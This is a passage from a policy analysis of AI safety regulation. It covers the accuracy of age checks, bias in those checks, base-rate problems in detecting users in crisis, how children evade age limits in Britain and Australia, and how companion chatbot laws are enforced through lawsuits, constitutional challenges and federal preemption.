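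The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported in 2014 that the most accurate age-estimation software it had tested was wrong by 4.3 years on average. When NIST began a new series of tests in 2024, the average error for people aged 13 to 16 ranged from 2.5 to 5.2 years, depending on the developer, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST ACCS*. By October 2024 the best result for that age group was an average error of 1.88 years, from the British company Yoti, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*. Yoti's software still placed only 57% of 13- to 16-year-olds in the correct age group. A two-year error can easily cause a 17-year-old to be classed as an adult, though it hardly matters for a 40-year-old.

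Australia's government funded a trial with many more teenagers before it barred under-16s from holding social media accounts. The next table uses figures from the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025) to show how often software from six companies judged people to be 16 or over.

| True age | Judged to be 16 or over |
|---|---|
| Under 13 | 25% |
| 13 | 38% |
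| 14 | 59% |
| 15 | 73% |
| 16 | 86% |
| 17 | 91% |
| 18 | 98% |

These averages leave out two companies whose software consistently performed badly at this age limit. The trial report also gives two figures for how often the software wrongly blocked 16-year-olds, 13.9% in its table and 8.5% in its text, but most 15-year-olds got through whichever is correct.

The software must have tended to overestimate the ages of the 15-year-olds, because otherwise fewer than half of them would have passed. A company can correct for this by requiring a higher estimated age, and the testers recommended such a buffer. For a limit of 16, a service would accept only people whose estimated age was 19 or more and send anyone close to the limit to a second check. The buffer stops most of the children, but it also sends many 16- and 17-year-olds to a second check that may require a document they don't have. Ofcom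 found that four of the five social media services that used facial estimation to guard adult content had no buffer.

The checks are less accurate for some groups than for others. In the Australian trial, accuracy near the age limits was lower for people who looked female. The average error was 2.55 years for people with the lightest skin and 3.01 years for those with the darkest, 18% more. The testers called this difference acceptable under the "four-fifths rule", which US employment regulators devised to detect discrimination in hiring and similar decisions. But that rule compares outcomes, such as who gets a job, and the testers applied it to the size of the error in years, not to the outcome users care about, which is whether the check wrongly blocks them. The Guardian analysed the trial's data and found that the software was less accurate for people of Indigenous or south-east Asian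 background, according to Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial’s statement on bias called into question in data analysis*.

### Guessing from behaviour

A company can also infer age from how someone uses its product. OpenAI introduced such a system in January 2026. It uses the general topics a user discusses, the times of day they are active, how long the account has existed and the age they gave. OpenAI's announcement, *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), gives no error rates.

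The Wall Street Journal later reported that the system had classed minors as adults about 12% of the time, according to Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*. The Decoder, summarising the same report, said there were about 100 million under-age users a week. If both figures are right, the system would treat about 12 million of them as adults. OpenAI may have improved the system since.

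It also misclassifies adults as teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were put in the teenage version and disliked having to prove their age to get out. A nurse who works nights and asks ChatGPT about her son's biology homework could look a lot like a teenager. Because the prediction can change, an adult who has used the product for a year may suddenly lose features.

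The main attraction of inference is that most users don't have to do anything extra, but the company has to keep analysing what they do. Ofcom points out that a child must use a service for a while before the company can infer her age, so a 13-year-old might confide in a chatbot for days or weeks before the protections start. Four of the social media companies in Ofcom's sample rely on inference as their first check after asking for an age. Ofcom has serious doubts about how well some of these systems work, and thinks some may have missed large numbers of children.

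### An age signal from the phone

Under California's Digital Age Assurance Act, which takes effect in January 2027, the operating system rather than each app collects the user's age when someone sets up an account. The operating system and the app store then send each app a signal showing whether the user is under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or an adult. The app's developer doesn't see a face or a document. As Eichen and Leong explain, a developer that receives the signal legally counts as knowing the user's age range.

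The signal resembles the child flag that ITIF proposed, but it also covers adults. Its accuracy depends on the answer someone gave when setting up the phone, because the Act doesn't require the operating system to check that answer against a document. If a 13-year-old is given her father's old phone, still logged in to his account, the signal will identify her as an adult to every app on it.

The signal may not be available if she opens the chatbot in a web browser. The company then has to meet a separate standard. California's draft rules for that standard allow facial estimation and identity documents but not self-declaration. So she might have to show her face to use the chatbot in a browser, while the app on her phone relies on an age that she or her parents typed in years ago. Colorado's draft rules for chatbots would allow largely the same estimation methods.

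### The same check on a common trait and a rare one

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users, of whom 100,000 are minors. An age check catches 95% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It misses 5,000 minors and flags 45,000 adults. Altogether it flags 140,000 people, and about a third of them are adults.

Now suppose the company uses a check with the same error rates to find people who may be planning suicide. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. In a group of 1,000,000, that would be about 1,500 people.

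| Among 1,000,000 users | Minors | People with signs of suicidal planning |
|---|---|---|
| Number the rule should protect | 100,000 | 1,500 |
| Found | 95,000 | 1,425 |
| Missed | 5,000 | 75 |
| Other people wrongly flagged | 45,000 | 49,925 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 32% | 97% |

The check is equally accurate in both columns. A much larger share of its flags are wrong in the second because almost no one it examines there is in crisis, so the 5% it wrongly flags far outnumber the people it flags correctly. For even half of those flags to be right, the check could wrongly flag no more than about one person in 700.

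A real check might well do better than 5%, because someone who writes that she has chosen a date to die is easier to recognise than someone who looks 17. But a check that responds only to explicit statements will miss people who never make one.

### Conditions that no document shows

A passport can confirm someone's age, but no document records whether they are in crisis this week. The only way to find people in crisis without asking them is to look for signs in what they write.

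OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that, besides the 0.15% of weekly users with signs of suicidal planning, 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% might be unusually attached to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so about 1.2 million people showed signs of suicidal planning and about 560,000 showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

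These numbers come from OpenAI's own detection methods, so they have the same problem as the worked example. The company says small differences in how it measures such rare conversations can change the results significantly, and that it has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases. One of its examples is a frightened user who believes aircraft are stealing his thoughts, but a novelist who wants help with a paranoid narrator might write much the same sentences.

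When OpenAI asked clinicians whether its models' replies in these conversations were acceptable, the clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. Judging from text alone whether the user is ill is probably no easier.

OpenAI did not publish a figure for dementia. Software might be able to detect it, because the disease affects language early. Garrard and colleagues reported in 2005 that Iris Murdoch's last novel, written shortly before her Alzheimer's diagnosis, had a poorer vocabulary than her earlier books. A chatbot with a long memory would have more everyday writing to compare than most doctors see. But tiredness, alcohol, a new medicine or a switch to a second language can also make someone's writing simpler or more repetitive.

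Checking a smaller group would help. The maker of a payment agent could check only customers over 65, if it knew their ages. About one in ten Americans over 65 has dementia, so with the error rates above, about a third of the people flagged would not have it, as in the age example. The company would still be telling thousands of healthy older people, or their families, that they might have dementia.

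To find 1,425 users in crisis in the invented example, the company also has to analyse the conversations of 998,500 people who are not in crisis. Some of them will stop confiding in the chatbot if they know about this, and the people with the most to hide may be the first to stop. The company also acquires a list of users who seem suicidal or psychotic. The list goes out of date quickly, and an insurer, an employer or a hostile spouse might want to see it.

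Much of OpenAI's response avoids these problems by changing the conversation and leaving the person's account alone. ChatGPT can show a crisis line number, pass the conversation to a safer model or suggest a break. The company also trained the model to reply better, which can help even users whom no detector has flagged. On more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share of replies that met OpenAI's standards rose from 77% to 91%. OpenAI set those standards and used its own automated grader, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

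### Evasion in Britain

Even a perfectly accurate age check fails if children can get around it. In a May 2026 survey of 2,299 British children aged 11 to 17, carried out for the government, 39% said they had got past an age check at least once and another 14% said they had tried and failed (BMG Research, *Children's circumvention behaviours online*, 2026).

Most of this evasion involved checks that simply asked for an age, so it is weaker evidence against age assurance than it seems. Among children who had pretended to be someone older, 45% had given a false date of birth, while 11% had used a parent's or relative's identity document, 5% had used someone else's, and 6% had used a disguise or an altered image. About 24% of all the children had pretended to be someone older, so fewer than 3% of the total had used a parent's or relative's document.

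One in ten of all the children had got past a check by making their device appear to be in another country. Many of them probably used a virtual private network (VPN), which sends traffic through a computer elsewhere. Children may not admit everything in a survey, especially one that reaches many of them through their parents. In Ofcom's own research, 5% of children said they had used a VPN in the previous six months to reach content or features meant for older people. Daily use of VPN apps in Britain doubled to about 1.5 million people after the rules began and then fell to 900,000 by November 2025, but nobody knows how many of these users were children.

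Children more often go to a different site than defeat an age check. In the BMG survey, 37% of children had chosen a site, app or game because it had no age check, and 34% because its check was easy to get around. Ofcom observed the same pattern when it measured what children did online. It found that 8% of the children tried to reach pornography, and that half of those reached only sites with age checks. Most of their visits to pornography sites lasted less than 30 seconds, which suggests that the checks often worked. But nearly half of the pornography sites that children visited had no check. Daily visitors to one such site rose from almost 10,000 to about 25,000, though the new visitors may have been mostly adults.

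Borrowed accounts are harder to count. Ofcom suggested that some children still see harmful material because they use or share an adult's account, according to RPC's *Online Safety*. No check at sign-up can stop this, because an adult did open the account. Waymo has the same problem when a parent orders a ride for a child, so it also tries to detect minors inside the car.

### Evasion in Australia

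Australia's age limit for social media accounts took effect on 10 December 2025. Platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December and blocked over 300,000 more by March 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*.

Far fewer children actually left. According to eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, the share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, a drop of about a fifth. Politis' *Most Australian Teenagers Still Using Social Media Despite Under-16 Ban* reports that more than 80% of the young people surveyed still used social media in March. The number of accounts removed is a poor measure of success, since one child may have several accounts and may have abandoned some years ago.

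Most of these children needed little skill to stay on social media. About half of the teenagers still using the apps said the platforms had never checked their age, according to The Next Web's *Most Australian teens are still on social media*. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026) found that some platforms let under-16s repeat the same check until they passed.

Repeated attempts can defeat a check that is only moderately accurate. In the Australian trial, a 13-year-old had a 38% chance of passing as 16. If the attempts were independent, three tries would give her a 76% chance of passing at least once. The true figure is probably lower because her face stays the same, but she can change the lighting, the angle and her make-up. Allowing only one attempt before switching to a different method would remove much of this advantage.

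The Australian results are therefore better evidence of lax checking by companies than of how many children could defeat a serious check. eSafety is following more than 4,000 children and their families for two years, which should show whether use falls as enforcement improves. None of this evidence comes from AI companions, which children may find easier to replace than a social network because a new companion app works without their friends.

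### How accurate is accurate enough?

A person-based limit does more good than harm when the people it protects gain more than the people it wrongly restricts lose. Suppose the limit turns off a chatbot's unprompted messages. In the invented figures used earlier, those messages gave each adult 1 unit of benefit a month and did each child 5 units of harm. An age check that finds 95,000 minors would then prevent 475,000 units of harm a month, while the 45,000 adults it wrongly flags would lose 45,000 units of benefit. On these numbers, it doesn't matter much that about a third of the flags are wrong, particularly if adults can correct the mistake within minutes.

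Evasion matters more, because children who leave may move to a more harmful app. If the new app is as harmful as the old one, the limit does more good than harm until about 90% of the minors it identifies have left. If the new app is twice as harmful, each child who leaves is 5 units worse off than before, and the limit does more harm than good once about 45% have left. If the check also harms each of the 900,000 adults by a tenth of a unit through lost privacy, the 45% threshold falls to about 36%.

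But a positive total is not enough. Suppose a company uses facial estimation without a buffer to enforce a limit of 16, and its under-age users are split evenly between ages 13, 14 and 15. At the Australian trial's average rates, the company would miss 57% of them. The 43% it caught might still be better off, but parents who believed that the limit worked might stop supervising the children it missed.

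A reasonable standard for an age limit would be to identify at least 95% of children who are at least two years too young, wrongly flag no more than 5% of adults, give those adults a quick way to appeal, and lose fewer than a third of the children to other services. Document checks and facial age estimation with a generous buffer can probably meet the first part. Appeals are further from the standard. Ofcom found that many services had no appeal process and only six could report how many appeals had succeeded. Meeting the last part depends on whether the rule covers the services children would move to.

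For rare conditions, the acceptable error rate depends almost entirely on what the company does when the check flags someone. In the example, the check wrongly flags 35 people for each person in crisis it finds. If the company responds by showing a crisis line's number, those 35 people lose a few seconds, and the check is clearly worth using. If the company suspends their accounts for a month or calls the police, the check would need to be far more accurate than any developer has shown it can be.

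The same reasoning applies to the man with early dementia and his payment agent. An agent that froze accounts whenever a customer's writing seemed confused would also freeze the accounts of many people who were merely tired. Banks already have a gentler method of phoning customers before sending unusual payments. The bank only has to notice that the payment is unusual, not decide whether the customer is ill.

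## Can the limits be enforced?

A rule that identifies the right people does little to protect them if a company can ignore it with little penalty. The maker of an insulin pump can't ignore the rules, because the FDA has to authorise the pump before the company can sell it. A chatbot company usually faces enforcement only after somebody has been harmed and a prosecutor or a family has gone to court.

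### Three gatekeepers

A gatekeeper is a body or firm that can block a product before it harms anyone. Medical devices and robotaxis in California have strong gatekeepers, but companion chatbots mostly have none.

| | Medical device | Robotaxi in California | Companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides before use | The FDA, on evidence about the patient group | The DMV and the CPUC, through permits | Usually only the company; an app store can refuse the app |
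| Who can see a breach | Doctors, patients and the FDA, which receives injury reports | Police, other drivers and anyone with a phone camera | The company, the user, and a parent who reads the conversation |
| Main sanction | No authorisation, or a recall | A restricted or suspended permit | Damages, fines or a court order |
| How people evade the rule | Off-label use; selling the product as "wellness" | A parent orders the ride | A false age, another app, a new label or a model run at home |

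A permit makes enforcement much faster. California's DMV ordered Waymo off the freeways five days after the second of the incidents it cited, without having to prove that anyone had been hurt. By contrast, Sewell Setzer's mother sued Character.AI and waited 15 months for a settlement.

The other difference is that a chatbot's conversation with a 13-year-old is hard to observe because it is private, as it should be. Adam's Law tries to solve this with independent audits. Earlier versions of the bill would have sent every audit to the state's Attorney General and required an annual public report, according to CalMatters (2026). One version summarised by the California Legislature would also have let qualified researchers study anonymised audit data. The enacted law lets the Attorney General obtain an audit report only for cause, and the report stays confidential.

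A legislature could instead require a permit for any AI companion offered to children. The regulator would then have to keep re-examining products whose underlying models change every few months. In the United States, the permit requirement would also face the objection that the government was demanding advance permission for speech.

### What a breach costs

The main companion chatbot laws therefore rely on damages paid after harm occurs. The Oregon and Washington laws include a right to sue (Orrick, *2026 State Chatbot Laws*, 2026), as does Adam's Law (Gonzalez, *CALIFORNIA OPENS THE COURTHOUSE DOOR*, 2026).

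| Law | Who can sue | What they can get |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Anyone injured by a violation | A court order; actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater; legal fees |
| California SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | Certain public prosecutors; a child who suffers actual harm, or the child's parent or guardian | For families, actual damages and legal fees |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Individuals | $1,000 per violation |
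| Washington HB 2225 | Individuals and the state | Damages and penalties under consumer protection law |
| New York's 2025 companion law | The attorney general | Up to $15,000 a day |

A fixed sum helps a family that can't put a dollar figure on the harm. Under Adam's Law, parents still have to show that the company broke the rules and that the violation caused their child actual harm. If a company leaves the chatbot's memory switched on but nobody can prove an injury, only a prosecutor can act. According to CalMatters' record of the bill, earlier versions would also have let families seek punitive damages.

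The more people claim the $1,000, the more it deters companies. Suppose a company earns $10 a month from each of 50,000 under-age users, or $6 million a year. If five families sue and each wins $1,000, the company pays $5,000 plus legal fees and has a strong financial reason to continue. If a court lets all 50,000 users claim together and they win, the company pays $50 million for the same violation. But every member of that class action would need to have suffered some injury, and companies will contest whether they all did.

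Other states have left enforcement to the attorney general alone. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* found this in the most restrictive of the chatbot bills it examined from six states in March 2026. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, warned that some attorneys general lack the staff to enforce them. Businesses reply that private suits encourage frivolous claims, and a law that awards $1,000 for each missing disclosure might well attract some.

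### The record so far

No court appears to have ruled on a claim under SB 243 in the law's first eleven months. Most of the other companion laws don't take effect until 2027, so the enforcement record consists almost entirely of cases under older laws.

Italy acted first, in February 2023, when its data protection authority ordered Luka, the US company behind the companion app Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority cited risks to children and emotionally fragile people, and the lack of a real age check. It could act quickly because data protection law didn't require it to prove an injury first. It fined Luka €5 million more than two years later, when it found that Replika's age checks were still inadequate.

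In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. The FTC uses such orders to gather information, without accusing the companies of wrongdoing. It began a similar inquiry into social media and video streaming in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024, when children who had been 15 at the start were already adults.

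On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI. Its 83-page complaint names chief executive Sam Altman and treats ChatGPT as a defective product, according to The Next Web (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* adds that the state wants civil penalties and an order to stop OpenAI collecting certain data from children under 13 without a parent's consent. On 28 September, Florida asked for a temporary injunction, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026). An injunction would come closer to what a gatekeeper does, since a judge can grant one before the trial.

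Eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states share lawyers and much of the wording of their complaints but filed separately, so nine state courts, counting Florida's, will consider many of the same claims. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa adds a separate claim about how OpenAI tested autonomous agents.

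OpenAI responded that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants rules for the whole industry, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the incidents in the complaints may predate August, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens. The states doubt that the new version is safer, but the courts may spend years examining products the company has since replaced.

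These suits show that a state can act without a law on AI companions. Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have passed such laws, but they don't apply until 2027. A claim of deception depends on what the company told the public, so a small companion app company that never promised its app was safe would be harder to sue for deception than OpenAI.

Forty-two attorneys general took part in litigation against Meta in 2023, and in August 2026 the company agreed to an $18 billion settlement and stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram. A coalition of the same size is now investigating OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe* describes a New York-led subpoena for documents on how the company keeps users engaged and handles minors. A subpoena lets prosecutors see inside a company, which they otherwise can't do, but they need a reason to issue one, and so far they have concentrated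 on the best-known chatbot.

### Is a chatbot's reply speech?

American companies can also argue that a limit violates the First Amendment, which restricts government control of speech. The Supreme Court's decision in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) helps states that want age checks. The Court upheld, six to three, a Texas law that requires websites to verify that visitors are adults if more than a third of the site's content is sexual material harmful to minors. It reasoned that children have no right to see such material, that a state may therefore demand proof of age, and that the burden on adults is incidental. It applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law survives if it advances an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

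The same reasoning would probably cover an age check on a chatbot that offers sexual role-play. It applies much less well to a chatbot that is only affectionate, because children have a right to most other speech. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court applied strict scrutiny, which few laws survive, and struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. Under New York's rule, a chatbot may not present a comment on a child's essay as its own opinion. A judge could treat this rule like the video game ban because it regulates the content of a reply.

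All of this assumes that a chatbot's output is speech. In May 2025 the federal judge in the Setzer case wrote that she wasn't yet prepared to hold that it is. But she let Character.AI argue that its users have a right to receive what the chatbot writes. Because the case settled, no appeals court will review her ruling.

Limits on what an agent does should be easier to defend than limits on what a chatbot says. A law that requires a parent to approve a 15-year-old's purchases regulates the transaction, however the agent suggests it. Unprompted messages fall in between. At the end of 2024, a federal judge blocked California's limits on when social media companies may send minors notifications but left its limits on personalised feeds in place. Companion companies could use that ruling to challenge the requirement in Adam's Law that notifications be off by default.

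As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on a constitutional challenge to a companion chatbot law. In the nearest case, NetChoice, a technology trade group, is asking a federal court to strike down California's mental health warning labels for social media. It argues that the state can't force a service to "act as a mouthpiece", according to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*. A notice that a chatbot is software has a better chance of surviving such a challenge because it is true and undisputed.

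### Federal attempts to override state law

The federal government could also override the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. But that December President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also put some states' broadband funding at risk and called for a draft federal law to override state ones.

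The order exempts child safety laws from that draft law, but not from the task force or the funding conditions. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress let states keep enforcing generally applicable laws that protect children. A statute written specifically for companion chatbots may not count as generally applicable.

The exemption itself depends on who is affected, and it covers only laws that protect children. A state law requiring a second person to approve a payment agent's transfers would protect the man with early dementia, but it wouldn't be exempt because it isn't a child safety law. Illinois's limits on AI therapy wouldn't be exempt either. As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed a general override, so the state laws due to start in January still stand.

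### Foreign services

A company with no staff or money in a country has little reason to pay that country's fines. In October 2025 the British regulator Ofcom fined the US message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring requests for information. 4chan refused to pay, and had already sued Ofcom in an American court. A foreign companion app could do the same, so the state would have to work through local firms such as app stores, payment companies and internet providers. These firms can make an app harder to find or pay for, but a determined 15-year-old can still use it in a browser.

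Capability limits are only a little easier to enforce. The EU can demand documents from a foreign developer that sells a powerful model in Europe, but it relies heavily on the developer to report how much computing power the training used. Task limits can be enforced very well for driving, because a foreign robotaxi company has to put its cars on local streets, where the police can stop them. For therapy, they are no easier to enforce than an age limit, because an AI therapist can operate from anywhere.

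### Models run at home

Limits are even harder to enforce on open-weight models, which anyone can download. IAPP's *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you* explains that companion chatbot laws apply to whoever makes the chatbot available to the public, regardless of the underlying model. If a teenager runs a model on her own laptop, there may be no such operator, and nobody can check her age, end the session after an hour or recall the model. A hobbyist who publishes a ready-made companion app could count as an operator, but a developer who publishes only the weights probably doesn't.

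A capability limit can be enforced only before the developer publishes the model's weights. Enforcing a task limit again depends on whether the task takes place outside the home. In 2016 the start-up Comma.ai cancelled a driver-assistance device after US regulators asked about its safety, then published the software for anyone to install. Police can still stop a car that swerves, whoever wrote its software, but they have no way to notice a man using a model on his home computer as his therapist.

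But evasion undermines some limits more than others. An age limit on AI companions can still protect 98% of children if the other 2% run one at home. If 2% of the people who want to build a biological weapon get hold of an unrestricted model, one of them may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Models run at home are therefore a more serious objection to relying on capability limits than to an age limit on companions, even though neither can be enforced on a user's own laptop.

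### New labels

A company can also try to avoid the limits by calling its companion chatbot a general assistant. This achieves little in California because, as Eichen and Leong point out, Adam's Law covers chatbots that can serve as companions even if the company didn't design them for that. Laws in Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska go further and cover most conversational AI open to the public, according to IAPP.

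Exemptions are an easier way for companies to avoid the limits, because an exempt product doesn't need to be relabeled. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* notes that many bills exempt customer service or workplace tools, although one chatbot may answer a billing question and then chat about anything. Five of the six bills that Transformer examined exempted chatbots housed within another service, which could have excused products from Google and Meta. Arizona's protections for minors applied only to an "account holder", so they would not have covered a child who never registered. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) describes technology companies trying to write safety rules that exempt some of their key products.

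Capability limits are clearly easier to enforce than task limits. The computing power used to train a model and its score on a virology test are the same whatever its maker calls it. Task limits are hardest to enforce when they depend on how a product is marketed, as some of the therapy laws do, and easiest when an outsider can observe the task.

### Private suits and the EU ban

The EU AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerability carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Bello y Villarino (2025) argues in *Civil Law Remedies as Tools for Regulatory Guidance and Enforcement* that public authorities can't enforce the ban alone. The Act doesn't define exploitation or significant harm, and an AI system may exploit a weakness that one person has on one particular day, such as the anniversary of a relative's death. Regulators would have to study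 individual cases across hundreds or thousands of systems to find the breaches.

He illustrates the difficulty with gambling advertisements. Australian researchers asked volunteers to share the Facebook advertisements they saw, and found some for an offshore casino that Australian law bans from operating or advertising in the country. Facebook showed each advertisement only to the people it had selected, so a regulator would normally never have seen it.

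His remedy is to let civil courts work out what counts as exploitation case by case and have regulators follow up. He takes the idea from Spain's 1908 usury law. Under that law, a borrower who accepted a grossly unfair loan out of distress or inexperience can have a court annul it, and a lender who loses three such cases also pays a fine. An AI regulator could similarly investigate a company after it lost several suits.

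The main weakness, which already limits consumer law, is that a vulnerable person has to notice the harm and act on it. Consumer groups can bring collective actions for people who don't, but the groups still have to discover the pattern of harm, perhaps by collecting donated data as the Australians did. Bello y Villarino does not propose letting people sue directly under the ban, because he fears this would distort the market, and he concedes that legal opinion generally opposes such suits. Without them, courts would interpret contract and consumer law, and a regulator might learn little from their rulings about the AI Act's own terms.

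### Counting breaches

Nobody publishes how often companion chatbots break the rules when they talk to children. Lawsuits can't supply the figure, because they include only breaches that somebody noticed and decided to sue over. Testers could estimate it by posing as 13-year-olds before and after a law takes effect. If a chatbot broke a rule in 20% of test conversations before the law and 10% afterwards, about 200 conversations in each period, a number a state could afford to run every month, would give an 80% chance of detecting the change.

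The testers should use accounts in states where families can sue and in states where only the attorney general can. If companies comply equally well in both, private suits do little to improve compliance. This comparison would be useless if a company runs one version nationwide, but the before-and-after test would still work.

From July 2027, California's SB 243 requires companies to report each year on how they handle suicidal users, and the state will post data from the reports online, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*. The reports will include how often each company referred users to crisis services. A rising number could mean that a company's chatbot had become better at recognising a crisis or that more of its users were in one, and it won't include the crises that the chatbot missed. The state would learn more by publishing the audit results under Adam's Law, with trade secrets removed.

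Regulators should also record how they learned of each breach and how many days passed before it stopped. Keeping the same records for closed freeway lanes and for attempts to get around weapons safeguards would show whether age limits are harder to enforce than other limits. The records would also show where to spend money. If the undercover tests imply 10,000 breaches a month and the authorities hear of ten, raising the fine tenfold would multiply a company's expected penalty by ten, but finding one breach in ten would multiply it by a hundred.
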